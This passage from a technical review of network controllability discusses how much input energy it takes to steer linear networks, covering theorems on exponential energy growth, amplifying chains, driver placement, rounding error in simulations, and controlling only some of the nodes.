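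If the input excites all patterns equally, this is the least energy needed to move pattern i by one unit and leave all the others at zero. Each other pattern contributes one factor, which is large if its eigenvalue is close to that of pattern i. These factors are the inverses of those in the estimate by Antoulas and colleagues.

If the broadcaster has five listeners whose opinions decay at rates 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, moving the fourth by one unit and leaving the others where they were takes an energy of 793,800. With ten listeners and rates from 1 to 10, the seventh is the hardest to move alone, and doing so takes an energy of about 1.9 × 10¹³.

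The product becomes a growth rate as the network gets larger. Baggio (2023), in *Control Energy Exponents in Large-Scale Networks*, sets out three conditions:

- cond(V) grows no faster than some power of n, so the network is close enough to normal.
- The eigenvalues stay within a bounded region and keep a fixed distance from the imaginary axis, so that no pattern comes close to lasting forever.
- The smallest change to A and B that would make the network uncontrollable shrinks no faster than a power of 1/n.

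The first two conditions imply that the worst-case energy grows at least exponentially for any fixed number of drivers. The third rules out faster growth. If all three hold, there is one driver, and the eigenvalues settle into a density φ as n grows, then the energy grows like e^(ρn), where

**ρ = 2 · max over λ of ∫ log |(λ + μ) / (λ − μ)| φ(μ) dμ**

This is the logarithm of the product above, divided by n, for the pattern that is hardest to isolate. Baggio and Zampieri applied the formula to structured and random networks. In the three cases below, each node on its own decays at rate 3, and there is one driver node.

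| Network | ρ | Growth in energy per added node |
|---|---|---|
| Line, links of weight 1 in both directions | 4.13 | 62-fold |
| All nodes linked, random weights, equal in both directions | 5.29 | 198-fold |
| All nodes linked, random weights, independent in each direction | 4.61 | 100-fold |

For the third network, Baggio marks the first and third conditions with a question mark, so its value is less certain than the others.

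At these rates, ten extra nodes on the line multiply the energy by about 10¹⁸. Weaker damping does not slow this growth much. For a line with decay rate δ and link weight α, the formula gives growth per node of ((δ + α + √(δ² + 2δα)) / α)². The line is stable at every length only if δ is at least 2α, and at that limit the energy still grows 34-fold per node. The energy therefore grows exponentially on every stable symmetric line of this kind, whatever its weights.

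One input can still steer such a line in some directions without exponentially growing energy. Baggio's *Sandwich Bounds for Gramian and Hankel Spectra* bounds every eigenvalue of W from both sides for the line with δ = 2 and α = 1. The bounds show that the energy for the easiest log n directions grows no faster than a power of n. But in any fixed share of the n directions, however small, the hardest direction takes energy that grows exponentially with n.

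The exact rate for networks with several inputs is still unknown.

### Slow and oscillating patterns

*Minimum energy control for complex networks* (Lindmark and Altafini, 2018) examines how the energy depends on the real parts of the eigenvalues. It considers transfers between any two states, including returning a disturbed network to rest. Fast patterns take more energy to control, whether they decay or grow. If a single node decays at rate r, moving it from zero to 1 over a long horizon takes an energy of 2r, because the input must work against the decay. If the node instead grows at rate r, moving it away from zero takes almost no energy, but returning it from 1 to zero takes the same 2r.

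In one study, researchers built random networks of 1,000 nodes whose eigenvalues fill an ellipse, squeezed the ellipse towards the imaginary axis, and placed drivers at random. For every number of drivers, the networks whose eigenvalues lay closest to that axis took the least energy to steer, on all three measures used. The results are averages over 100 networks, each with 100 sets of weights.

They conclude that slow and nearly oscillating networks are easier to control. The Cauchy formula suggests that, with one input, oscillation rather than slowness changes the exponent. If every pattern becomes ten times slower and none of them oscillates, each ratio |λ_i + λ̄_j| / |λ_i − λ_j| stays the same, so the growth rate does too. The energy falls only tenfold, and the transfer takes ten times as long. If instead two patterns decay at rate ε and oscillate at frequencies that differ by 1, their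 squared ratio is 1 + 4ε², which is 5 for ε = 1 but only 1.0004 for ε = 0.01. With little damping, patterns of different frequency hardly interfere with each other, so an operator can drive each one at its own frequency.

Lindmark and Altafini show that, in the limit of no damping, W grows in proportion to the time allowed, so the energy falls in inverse proportion to it. They also recall the classical result that control signals limited to a fixed maximum size can steer a controllable linear network between any two states in finite time only if every eigenvalue lies on the imaginary axis.

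Power grids come fairly close to this case. For small disturbances, engineers model a grid as a set of coupled oscillators with weak damping. Using maps of several grids, including the North European one, Lindmark and Altafini varied the damping over four orders of magnitude and found that the control energy rose with the damping in every grid. This is probably the most realistic exception, but it requires weak damping, and grid operators generally want disturbances to die out. The exception does not cover opinions that drift back to their usual value without overshooting.

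### Chains that amplify

The other way to escape is to make signals grow as they travel. Take the one-way chain again, but let each link multiply the signal by a instead of 1/2. Each signal still sits on exactly one node at time T, so W is diagonal, with entries

1, a², a⁴, …, a^(2(n−1))

If a is below 1, the smallest entry is the last one, a^(2(n−1)), and the worst-case energy grows exponentially with n. If a is 1 or more, the smallest entry is the first, which equals 1, so the worst-case energy is 1 at every length and the driver itself is the node that takes the most energy to move. With a = 2, moving the last of ten nodes by one unit takes a signal of 1/512.

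This chain is stable despite the amplification. Every signal leaves at the far end, so the network is at rest n steps after the last input. Only a non-normal network can combine large temporary growth with eventual decay.

Amplification works less well when nodes have memory. In the continuous-time version, each node decays at rate δ and receives its predecessor's value with weight α. For this line, Baggio gives a worst-case energy that grows by a factor of (1 + 2δ/α)² per node. With δ = 1, the factor is 9 for α = 1 and 2.25 for α = 4. It approaches 1 as the links get stronger but always stays above 1. A node that decays gradually also passes its value on gradually. Signals sent at different times therefore overlap at the far end, and the operator has to make them cancel.

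Baggio, Pasqualetti and Zampieri (2023), in *Energy-Aware Controllability of Complex Networks*, show that lengthening a line can reduce the energy needed to reach some targets while increasing it for others. When α is greater than δ, the largest eigenvalue of W grows like (α/δ)^(2n). At α = 4, each added node therefore divides the energy needed for the easiest target by 16 and multiplies the energy needed for the hardest by 2.25. An operator who looked only at average response, such as the trace of W, would think the line was becoming easier to control.

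They also give a test for whether a continuous-time network can escape at all. Let ω be the fastest rate at which the length of any state can grow at the first instant, when no input is applied. In a normal network, ω is just the decay rate of the slowest pattern, with a minus sign. In a non-normal network it can be positive even though everything eventually decays. If ω is negative, then with m drivers

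λ_min(W) ≤ constant · ν^(n/m), where ν = (‖A‖ + ω) / (‖A‖ − ω)

and ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches a state. Here ν is below 1. As long as ‖A‖ stays bounded and ω stays a fixed distance below zero as nodes are added, the energy grows exponentially. Temporary growth is therefore almost a requirement for escaping, but it is not sufficient, since the line with α = 4 has it and its worst-case energy still grows exponentially. Baggio and colleagues call a general description of non-normality in terms of the network "quite elusive".

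### Diameter and directional links

Amplifying chains are long. In 2015, Bianchin, Pasqualetti and Zampieri, in *The Role of Diameter in the Controllability of Complex Networks*, proved that for a large class of networks this is no coincidence. Their theorem, which gives the diameter correction described earlier, is about networks where every link runs in both directions, possibly with different weights but with the same sign. It also requires that, around every closed loop, the product of the weights is the same clockwise and anticlockwise. Then

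**λ_min(W) ≤ (a_max / a_min)^(2 · diameter) · μ^(2(⌈n_μ/m⌉ − 1)) / (1 − μ²)**

where a_max and a_min are the largest and smallest link weights in absolute value, and the rest is as in the theorem of Pasqualetti and colleagues.

The proof uses a separate unit for each node's value, chosen to make the network symmetric. It sets the unit to 1 at one node and works outwards. If a link has weight 4 in one direction and 1 in the other, changing the next node's unit by a factor of 2 makes the two weights equal. In general, each link changes the unit by at most a factor of √(a_max/a_min). The condition on loops ensures that two routes to the same node give the same unit. No node is more than one diameter away from the start, so the largest and smallest units differ by at most a factor of (a_max/a_min)^diameter. The square of this factor replaces cond(V)².

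The effect of this correction depends on the network's diameter. A binary tree with 1,023 nodes has a diameter of only 18. With one driver, a largest weight ten times the smallest, and every eigenvalue at most 0.9 in absolute value, the correction is 10³⁶ and the worst-case energy is still at least 6 × 10⁵⁶. A line with the same number of nodes has a diameter of 1,022, so under the same conditions the correction is 10²⁰⁴⁴ and the theorem gives no useful lower bound. With weights within fixed limits, a fixed number of drivers, and a fixed share of quickly fading patterns, the energy must grow exponentially whenever the diameter grows more slowly than n. This includes a tree laid over a square grid, whose diameter grows only like √n.

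A long diameter keeps the control energy low only if the links are also consistently stronger in one direction. Bianchin and colleagues consider trees, including lines, with random, independent weights. Along a path in such a tree, the logarithm of the unit takes a random step up or down at each link. After n links it has moved only about √n from its start, so the correction grows only like e^√n, which is too slow to cancel the bound's exponential growth even when the individual links are strongly asymmetric.

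For a ring, they show that consistent asymmetry is enough. Let every node pass its value forward with weight c and backward with weight b, and keep a share d of its own value. The two weights on the link that closes the ring are b̄ in the forward direction and c̄ in the backward direction. If b is at most c, c̄ is less than c, and

c − c̄ > 1 + b + d + b̄c̄/c

then one driver can reach every target of length one with an energy that stays below a fixed limit, whatever the number of nodes. So each forward link has to amplify, by enough to outweigh the backward leakage and the self-loop. In their numerical example, c is 1.12 and b, d and c̄ are all 0.01, and the worst-case energy hardly differs from 1 for rings of up to 100 nodes.

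This ring is nearly a line. A signal grows about 75,000-fold as it passes through 99 forward links of weight 1.12. If the closing link returned much of that signal to the driver, the signal would grow with every lap, so the link must be very weak for the ring to be stable. In the example, b̄ shrinks as the ring gets larger.

Rivers, pipelines and production lines have a long diameter and a clear direction, and some of them may amplify. Social, communication and biological networks mostly have short paths, and a short network cannot work like the chain, where each step of distance lets the operator address one more node separately. If the 1,023-node binary tree has only parent-to-child links and no self-loops, it needs 512 drivers by the counting method of Liu et al., however much its links amplify, because each of its 511 parents can be matched to only one child.

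The theorem does not apply to many directed networks. Food webs and gene regulatory networks consist largely of one-way links, and loops often fail the weight condition. Bianchin and colleagues only conjecture that diameter is decisive in general.

Bof, Baggio and Zampieri (2015), in *On the Role of Network Centrality in the Controllability of Complex Networks*, cover some of these cases. They take networks with non-negative weights in which every node can influence every other along directed paths. Let w_i measure how much node i influences the long-run state of the network, and v_i how strongly it takes part in that state. (These are the entries of the left and right eigenvectors for the largest eigenvalue.) Their bound is

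λ_min(W) ≤ [max (w_i/v_i) / min (w_i/v_i)] · σ^(n/m) / (σ²(1 − σ))

where σ is a number below 1 that is smaller when departures from the long-run state fade faster. If no node is much more influential than the others, the energy is high. Even very unequal influence only buys a certain number of nodes. Suppose the largest ratio w_i/v_i is a million times the smallest, σ is 0.8, and there is one driver. The minimum energy is about 630 for 100 nodes but 3 × 10¹² for 200.

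If friendship in a social network is mutual and everyone moves to the plain average of their friends' opinions, then v_i is the same for everyone and w_i is proportional to person i's number of friends. The ratio in brackets therefore cannot exceed the number of people. So hubs do not prevent control energy from growing exponentially in such a network if its disagreements fade at a rate that does not slow as the network grows. The bound is weak for long lines and rings, where σ approaches 1.

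### What amplification costs

A network that amplifies the operator's signals also amplifies every other signal. *The role of non-normality for control energy reduction in network controllability problems* (Lindmark and Altafini, 2018) quantifies this for a single node. The least energy needed to move node i by one unit, if the other nodes can end up anywhere, is 1/W_ii. If the drivers instead receive independent random noise of variance 1 at each step, the variance of node i is W_ii, so the energy times the variance is always 1. If amplification reduces the energy needed to move a node by a factor of a hundred, noise in the operator's own signals produces a hundred times the variance there.

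Noise can also enter at other nodes. The next table covers a one-way chain of 100 nodes whose first node is the driver. The last column gives the standard deviation of the last node when every node receives independent noise of variance 1 at every step.

| Link weight | Worst-case energy | Noise at the last node |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 × 10⁵⁹ | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 7.3 | 6.6 |
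| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 30,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 × 10²⁹ |

If the weight is below 1, the control energy grows exponentially with the length of the chain, and if it is above 1, the noise grows exponentially instead. Both stay moderate only when the weight is within about one per cent of 1, and this range narrows as the chain gets longer. A designer can aim for a weight in this range, but there is little reason to expect one in an untuned network.

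The chain amplifies other people's inputs as well as the operator's. At a link weight of 1.1, someone who reaches node 50 can move the last node by one unit with a signal of less than 0.01. The operator at the head needs an even smaller signal, but to keep the last node at the desired value, he has to know about the intervention and respond in time, and his signals take 99 steps to arrive. Worst-case energy is a poor guide here because it is calculated as if there were no inputs but the operator's.

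Directionality can also help more modestly, by guiding the choice of drivers. Lindmark and Altafini rank nodes by the ratio of their total outgoing to total incoming link weight, and place drivers on the highest-ranked nodes. In sparse random networks of 1,000 nodes, this more than doubled the smallest eigenvalue compared with random placement. In networks where the number of links varies widely between nodes, the increase was about two orders of magnitude. They also tested 12 real networks, including food webs, metabolism, a trust network and US airports, with link weights drawn from a uniform distribution. The gain was often several orders of magnitude.

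These gains are weak evidence about steering with few inputs. In the airport network, 582 of the 1,572 nodes were already drivers to ensure structural controllability, and the ranking added 495 more. The network therefore had fewer than two nodes per driver, and the tests do not show whether a better choice of drivers changes the exponent when there are few of them.

### Drivers on the boundaries of clusters

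If a network neither oscillates nor amplifies, the remaining option is to use many well-placed drivers. In their decoupled control strategy, Pasqualetti and colleagues divide the network into clusters, put drivers on the boundaries between them, and then compute the inputs for each cluster separately. The ring cut into blocks, described earlier, is a simple case.

Suppose every node with a link from another cluster is a driver, as in that ring. The drivers then have to cancel any input from other clusters and steer their own cluster to its part of the target state.

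The steering energy does not depend on the number of clusters. A target of length one divides into one piece per cluster, and the squared lengths of the pieces add up to 1. If no cluster needs more than E units of energy for a target of length one, then all of them together need at most E. Cancelling takes more energy when the links between clusters are strong, but this energy is also limited because it depends on how far the steering moves the clusters' states. Pasqualetti and colleagues conclude that, with enough drivers, the energy depends only on how controllable the clusters are and how strongly they are coupled. In their examples from power grids, social networks and epidemics, the strategy did better than existing control methods.

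The number of drivers still grows in proportion to the number of nodes, as the lower bound for stable symmetric networks requires, but the proportion varies. Cutting a ring into blocks of 20 nodes requires drivers at 10 per cent of the nodes. In a square grid cut into 20-by-20 blocks, 76 of the 400 nodes in each block, or 19 per cent, lie on its boundary. Larger blocks have a smaller share of their nodes on the boundary, but each driver has more nodes to steer, and the energy needed within a block rises exponentially with the number of nodes per driver.

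Many real networks have clusters, so this exception is probably more common than the amplifying chain. But a cluster helps only if few of its members have links outside it. Friends in a close group usually know people elsewhere too, and in a random network almost every node has neighbours in other clusters, however we draw the boundaries. In such networks, nearly all nodes would have to be drivers. The strategy also fixes all inputs in advance, so the operator needs to know the link weights well enough to predict what each cluster will receive from its neighbours.

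## Simulations on artificial networks

For a directed, irregular network, cond(V) is often so large that the bound of Pasqualetti and colleagues gives little information. Researchers can instead generate such networks at random, compute the Gramian W and calculate the control energy from it. This works for any link weights and covers ordinary targets as well as the one that requires the most energy. However, computers store a limited number of digits, and the resulting rounding error corrupts the smallest eigenvalue of W first.

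### Energy and the time allowed

Yan, Ren and colleagues (2012), in *Controlling complex networks*, studied how the energy depends on the horizon when there is one driver. They used random networks, in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of a link, and scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have far more links than the rest. All links run both ways with equal weight. Each node's state moves towards those of its neighbours and also decays at a common rate a. If a is negative enough, the states grow instead of returning to rest.

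One set of calculations uses a scale-free network with 500 nodes, an average of six links per node and a = 2, starting at rest. Over short horizons T, the energy needed to reach the easiest target of length one falls as 1/T. It then levels off at about 2(a + k), where k is the driver's number of links. Because the slowest pattern decays at rate 2, extending the horizon beyond one time unit reduces the energy by at most about 2 per cent. The minimum rises with k because a node with many neighbours loses its value to them quickly. It is about 10 units of energy for a driver with three links and about 112 for a hub with 54.

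The worst-case energy also stays above a fixed minimum, however long the horizon T, unless every pattern grows by itself. Yan and colleagues computed this energy for networks of only 20 nodes, and for the opposite task of bringing a network back to rest. In a stable network, this task takes less and less energy as the horizon lengthens, since the network returns to rest by itself. Networks in which every pattern grows are the informative case, because reversing time turns the task into steering a stable network away from rest, with every entry of A reversed in sign and the energy unchanged. In this case, the worst-case energy at first fell roughly as 1/T³⁶, so halving a short horizon multiplied it by about 7 × 10¹⁰. Over longer horizons, it settled at a constant.

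This constant was much higher for scale-free networks than for random ones with the same average link strength. Yan and colleagues attribute this to nodes with the same neighbours, which respond to a distant driver in the same way, like the leaves of the three-node star. Such near-copies are more common when the number of links per node varies widely. They also sent one signal to several nodes at once. Each additional node lowered the energy needed to reach the easiest target, but adding a hub could raise the worst-case energy drastically, even though the theorem's bound falls as the signal reaches more nodes.

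In *Energy cost for controlling complex networks* (2018), Duan, Li and colleagues later derived approximate formulas for the worst-case energy with any number of drivers. If every node of a stable symmetric network is a driver, the energy levels off at twice the fastest decay rate, regardless of the number of nodes. With fewer drivers, their estimate uses the inverse of W, so evaluating it numerically for a large network leads to the same rounding problem.

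### Computed inputs that miss the target

Sun and Motter (2013), in *Controllability transition and nonlocality in network control*, tested whether a computer can find an input that steers a network to its target. Their networks have two-way links, ten per node on average, with the weights of links and self-loops drawn at random between −1 and 1. Because of the self-loops, the networks pass Kalman's test with a single driver. They placed drivers at random, computed the least-energy input in double precision (about 16 digits), and counted a success if the computed final state was within 10⁻⁶ of the target. The paper gives the horizon as zero, which is probably a typo for 1, the value in its chain example.

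The computation almost always failed when fewer than about 20 per cent of the nodes were drivers, and almost always succeeded when the share was slightly higher. The change was more abrupt in larger networks. A network of 100 nodes therefore needed about 20 drivers, although one is enough in theory. The threshold rose slowly with network size. This fits the theorem's conclusion that a fixed energy budget requires drivers in proportion to the number of nodes, although the limit here was on precision, not energy.

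Choosing the hubs or the least connected nodes as drivers, instead of random nodes, barely moved the curve. In scale-free networks of 300 nodes, success began at about the same share of drivers but rose more gradually when the number of links per node varied more.

The failures come from the condition number of W, the ratio of its largest to smallest eigenvalue. The error in the final state is roughly this number times the rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶. To keep the error below 10⁻⁶, the condition number must stay below about 10¹⁰. In the simulations it grew exponentially as nodes were added or drivers removed. Kalman's matrix for the same networks had a far smaller condition number, and its computed rank was reliably n, so the rank test did not detect the problem.

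Sun and Motter also found that the cheapest path to a nearby target can be very long. One of their examples is

dx₁/dt = x₁ + u

dx₂/dt = x₁

We can think of x₂ as a car's position and x₁ as its velocity. If the car is moving forward at velocity 1 and has to end up one centimetre further back at the same velocity, it must stop, reverse past the target and accelerate forward again. Its velocity goes from 1 to below zero and back, so the path is at least 2 long, however close the target is.

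The same applies to any node without a driver. If the node's value is rising, the operator can lower it only by first changing its neighbours enough to make it fall. Almost every starting state therefore has targets arbitrarily close by that require a long detour. The rest state is an exception if A has an inverse, because nothing is moving there. In networks of 100 nodes with 25 drivers, starting at distance 1 from rest, the average path length stayed almost constant as the target came closer. With 15 drivers and a target 0.01 away, it reached 10⁵, but this figure is doubtful because the computed inputs usually miss the target with so few drivers.

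These detours weaken a common argument for the linear model, that a nonlinear network behaves like a linear one near an equilibrium. Even if the start and target are both close to the equilibrium, the path between them may leave the region where the approximation holds.

### The longest control chain

In *The paradox of controlling complex networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2015) studied directed random and scale-free networks of 100 nodes, with drivers at the nodes chosen by the maximum-matching method of Liu et al. They varied how strongly a link's direction depended on which end had more links. They called a network practically controllable if the condition number of W was below 10¹². This limit follows from the same reasoning as Sun and Motter's, since a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ then leaves the final state accurate to about 10⁻⁴.

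The matching method requires the fewest drivers when links are about equally likely to point either way, and the share of practically controllable networks was also lowest there. For random networks with an average of four links per node, the share fell to about 10 per cent. With six or eight links, it was essentially zero over a wide range of direction probabilities. The pattern was the same in networks of 200 nodes. When the directions were strongly biased, the method required more drivers, and more of the networks were practically controllable.

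For networks that passed the limit, Chen and colleagues computed the energy needed to go from one random state to another over a horizon of 1. The published version, *Energy scaling and reduction in controlling complex networks* (2016), uses 10,000 networks for each distribution. The probability density of the energy E falls approximately as E^(−1.5), so the share of networks that need more than E falls approximately as 1/√E. Raising the threshold a hundredfold reduces that share only about tenfold. If this pattern held at arbitrarily high energies, the average energy would be infinite. The distribution leaves out the networks that failed the limit, which probably include most of those that need the most energy.

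Chen and his co-authors explain the exponent by control chains. A control chain is the shortest path by which a driver's signal reaches a node, and the longest one in the network contains the hardest node to reach. The energy needed to control a single chain rises steeply with its length, while the probability that a network's longest chain has a given length falls approximately exponentially. If each extra node made a chain ten times rarer and multiplied its energy by a hundred, the probability of needing at least energy E would fall as 1/√E, which gives an exponent of 1.5. The constants they estimate from simulations for these two rates have roughly the same ratio. A model with only two chains, joined by random links, also produced an exponent of about 1.5.

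The length of the longest chain also predicted the average control energy of the artificial networks well, but only for chains of three to seven nodes. It cannot be the general explanation, because the broadcaster's audience of 100 people has no chains and some targets there still require a lot of energy.

For networks where distance is the main obstacle, the explanation suggests adding a driver near the middle of each longest chain. In a single one-way chain, one extra input reduced the energy by nearly seven orders of magnitude. Chen and colleagues also tested a circuit of seven resistors and seven capacitors by calculation, which allowed them to compare the input energy with the electrical energy in joules. The two energies were similar in size, and one extra input reduced both by nearly ten orders of magnitude. In random networks whose longest chain had length 5, adding drivers in the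 middle removed almost all of the energy in nearly 40 per cent of cases, compared with 2 per cent when the same number of drivers were placed at random.

They also tried the method on maps of real networks. With drivers chosen by the matching method, 15 of 18 networks were practically uncontrollable (15 of 17 in the published version). A trust network of 32 students with six drivers needed an energy of 7.9 × 10¹⁰. Adding three drivers reduced this to 2.5 × 10⁵.

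In many of the maps, some nodes never reached their targets, whatever the energy. This was partly due to the networks' structure rather than to energy or precision. The method counts a node as matched if its only incoming link is a self-loop, so it gives that node no signal of its own, and no signal from elsewhere can reach it. By Lin's theorem, such a network is not structurally controllable until the operator connects a signal to that node.

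Moving the drivers may be enough to shorten the chains. Alizadeh, Pósfai and Ghasemi (2023), in *Input node placement restricting the longest control chain*, searched for the smallest set of drivers that makes a network structurally controllable and leaves no node more than a chosen number of links from a driver. The problem is NP-complete, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly, so they used an approximate method for large networks. Many real networks needed different drivers but few or no additional ones. The search uses chain length as a substitute for energy, so its results depend on how well chain length predicts energy.

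### Separating true energy from rounding error

Sun and Motter's failures and the limit of 10¹² both concern the condition number, λ_max/λ_min, which can be very different from the worst-case energy, 1/λ_min.

In the discrete-time one-way chain with 21 nodes and no self-loops, the eigenvalues of W run from 1 down to 4⁻²⁰ if each link halves the signal, and the worst-case energy is about 1.1 × 10¹². If each link doubles the signal, the eigenvalues run from 1 up to 4²⁰, and the worst-case energy is 1. The condition number is 1.1 × 10¹² in both cases, so both chains fail the test for practical controllability, even though the doubling chain can be steered to every target with little energy. W is diagonal in both cases, so a computer can invert it easily.

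The criterion can therefore reject a network just because some of its targets take extremely little energy to reach. *Networkcontrology* (2015) and Sun and Motter propose a similar criterion, that W should have full numerical rank, meaning that all its singular values exceed a threshold set by the available precision. If the threshold is relative to the largest singular value, this criterion has the same problem.

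An exact formula avoids rounding altogether. Sun and Motter give one for W in the case of a one-way chain in continuous time, with link weights of 1 and no self-loops. Apart from signs that do not affect the energies below, its entries are

W_ij = T^(i+j−1) / ((i + j − 1) · (i − 1)! · (j − 1)!)

Without the factorials and the powers of T, this is the Hilbert matrix, whose entries are 1/(i + j − 1) and whose inverse consists of known whole numbers. Moving the last of n nodes by one unit, with all the others ending at zero, therefore takes an energy of exactly

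(2n − 1) · [(2n − 2)! / (n − 1)!]² / T^(2n−1)

| Nodes | Energy over horizon 1 | Energy over horizon 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 720 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 2.5 × 10⁷ | 0.025 |
| 7 | 5.8 × 10¹² | 0.58 |
| 10 | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 590 |
| 20 | 7.2 × 10⁵⁶ | 7.2 × 10¹⁷ |

The very large energies over a horizon of 1 are therefore real. Chen and colleagues report that a chain of more than seven nodes exceeds their limit of 10¹². Computing the exact inverse shows that a seven-node chain already exceeds it, with a condition number of about 10¹³, compared with 10¹⁰ for six nodes. The exact calculation also confirms that an extra input reduces the energy. If a second signal enters the seven-node chain at node 4, moving the last node takes at most 100,800 units instead of 5.8 × 10¹².

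The energies also depend heavily on the horizon. Over 10 time units, no target of length one takes more than 400 units of energy in the seven-node chain. With link weights of 1, a signal has little time to cross several links in one time unit. Chen and colleagues mention that longer horizons lower the energy and make more networks practically controllable, but the energy distributions they present are for a horizon of 1. With more time, the share of networks that can be steered in practice might be much higher. Networks with decay would gain less, because the energy they need stays above a minimum however long the horizon is.

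Most networks have no exact formula, but repeating the calculation with more digits serves the same purpose, because failures caused by rounding disappear while truly high energies keep their values. Chen and colleagues say that higher precision helped with only a few of their networks, but they give no figures. Sun and Motter argue that more precision cannot help much in general, because the condition number grows exponentially while each extra digit raises the largest tolerable condition number only tenfold. They compare this to long-term prediction of a chaotic system, as does *Networkcontrology*.

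The comparison is more convincing for a physical operator than for a computer. If each added node multiplies the condition number by 100, the computer needs two more digits per node. The 20-node chain over a horizon of 1 needs about 60 digits, which standard high-precision software handles easily. An operator would have to know the link weights and deliver the signals with similar accuracy. If the energy is 10¹², the vector of signals has a norm of a million, so an error of one part in a million can be as large as the intended effect.

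The theorem of Pasqualetti and colleagues bounds λ_min(W) itself, so in networks where this bound is strong, greater precision cannot bring the energy below the limit it implies.

### Ordinary targets and larger networks

The theorem concerns the worst target, whereas Chen and colleagues used random ones. The difference is limited, because the average energy for a random target of length one is the mean of the 1/λ values, which is at least 1/n of the worst-case energy. If the worst-case energy in a network of 100 nodes is 10¹², the average is at least 10¹⁰. Li and Liu (2020), in *Controlling network dynamics*, accordingly state that the upper bound, not the lower one, determines the energy for a random target.

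However, few operators choose their targets at random. Moving all nodes in the same direction may take very little energy, as in the two-node example. Controlling only some of the nodes also takes less energy, as Klickstein, Shirin and Sorrentino (2017) found in *Energy scaling of targeted optimal control of complex networks*. For such goals, the distribution of energy over the intermediate directions matters more than the worst case or the average.

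The simulations extend the evidence to directed and irregular networks that the theorems cover poorly. With few drivers, these networks too usually required very high energy, or the computation failed. But the worst-case results of Yan and colleagues come from 20 nodes, and the artificial networks in the other two studies have at most a few hundred. Chen and colleagues' real networks have up to 3,772 nodes, but they differ in much more than size. None of these results establishes a growth rate for networks of many thousands of nodes.

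The exact chain shows how inaccurate extrapolation can be. Over a horizon of 1, going from two nodes to three multiplies the energy for the last node by 60, and going from nine to ten multiplies it by about 1,300, so the growth is faster than exponential. An exponential curve fitted to chains of three to seven nodes predicts about 10⁴⁵ for 20 nodes, whereas the true value is 7 × 10⁵⁶.

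## Distance from driver to target, and steering part of a network

The worst-case energy is calculated for an operator who cares where every node ends up, but few operators do. Someone who wants to raise the activity of three genes, or change the minds of ten voters, can usually let the other nodes end up in any state. Engineers call this target control. It can take far less energy than steering the whole network, and the saving depends on how many targets share each driver and how far they are from it.

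### Letting the other nodes go

Let C now be a table with one row per target node, containing a 1 in that node's column and zeros elsewhere. (The letter stood for Kalman's matrix earlier.) Then C x lists the values of the targets alone, and the least energy that brings them from rest to the values y is

**minimum control energy = y' (C W C')⁻¹ y**

The derivation is the same as for the whole network, except that Kalman's matrix has only the targets' rows. C W C' is W with only the targets' rows and columns.

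Deleting rows and columns of W before inverting it gives the energy for moving the targets when the other nodes may end anywhere, whereas inverting W first and then deleting gives the energy when all other nodes must end at zero. In the two-node example from the first section, moving the first node by one unit while the second ends at zero takes an energy of about 37. If the second node may end anywhere, the energy is 1/1.333, or 0.75, but the second node then moves too, ending at 1.07.

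Holding the other nodes at zero limits the target nodes to a slice through the ellipsoid of reachable states, while leaving the other nodes free lets the targets reach any point in the ellipsoid's projection. A thin ellipsoid tilted relative to the axes has narrow slices and wide projections.

Target control can also work in a network that is not controllable. Duan, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Energy cost for target control of complex networks*, give an example with four nodes and one driver, where two of the driver's neighbours have the same value whatever the input. The operator can still bring the driver, one of these neighbours and the remaining node to any three values. A target can also be a pattern across many nodes. *Low-dimensional controllability of brain networks* (2025) uses maps of 214 brain regions and targets only the strengths of a few large-scale patterns, so each row of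 C contains a pattern instead of a single 1.

### Energy and the number of targets

The broadcaster's ten listeners, whose opinions decay at rates 1 to 10, show how quickly the energy rises with the number of targets. The entry of W for listeners with rates a and b is 1/(a + b), even after some listeners are removed, so the product formula from the section on growth rates gives the exact energy for any group of targets. The table shows the energy needed to move the seventh listener by one unit.

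| Listeners who must end where they started | Energy |
|---|---|
| None | 14 |
| 6 | 2,366 |
| 6 and 8 | 532,350 |
| 5, 6, 8 and 9 | 1.2 × 10⁹ |
| All nine others | 1.9 × 10¹³ |

The message in the first row takes 14 units of energy and reaches every listener. It moves the seventh listener by 1, but it also moves the slowest by 1.75 and the fastest by 0.82. Target control takes little energy here only if the operator does not mind what happens to the other nine.

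The counting argument behind the theorem of Pasqualetti and colleagues also applies when only some nodes are targets. In a stable normal network, it gives the same lower bound, with targets per driver in place of nodes per driver. For a given number of targets, the bound does not depend on the size of the network.

Steering only part of a network avoids exponential growth in control energy only if the number of targets per driver stays small. If the targets are always a tenth of the nodes, the bound on the energy still grows exponentially with the size of the network, but with a tenth of the exponent.

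For directed networks, which are mostly not normal, the evidence comes from simulations. Klickstein and colleagues simulated steering random and scale-free networks of 500 nodes, with an average of 2.5 or 8 links per node, over a horizon of 1. They made about half the nodes drivers, each with its own signal, and chose targets at random. As the share of nodes targeted rose from 10 to 100 per cent, the average logarithm of the worst-case energy rose almost linearly. The slope, η, is how much that logarithm would rise if the share went from 0 to 100 per cent.

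In a network of 300 nodes with 75 drivers, η was 13.46. If the logarithm is to base 10, as in later work from the same group, halving the number of targets from 300 to 150 cuts the energy by a factor of about 5 million. If it is a natural logarithm, the factor is about 800. The slope hardly changed when the cost function also penalised large states along the way.

The energy saving was largest where full control required the most energy. Reducing the drivers from half of the nodes to a fifth roughly doubled η, and so did making the time horizon 10,000 times shorter. Concentrating the links on hubs raised η much more. It was 10 to 20 times as large in a scale-free network with a degree exponent just above 2 as in one with an exponent of 3 (a lower exponent means more very large hubs).

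The energy needed to steer every node in a network does not always indicate how much is needed to steer only some of them. Among the real networks that Klickstein and colleagues studied, an electronic circuit took more energy than a metabolic network when every node was a target, but less when fewer than 60 per cent were.

These results come from a fit rather than a proof. Klickstein and colleagues prove that removing a target never raises the worst-case energy, since it removes a requirement. Their equation for η defines the average change per target, and only the simulations show that this change is roughly constant. Rounding error probably does not explain the trend, because they calculated with 100 to 200 digits. The number of drivers is a more serious limitation, because when half the nodes are drivers, about half of any random set of targets receive their own signals.

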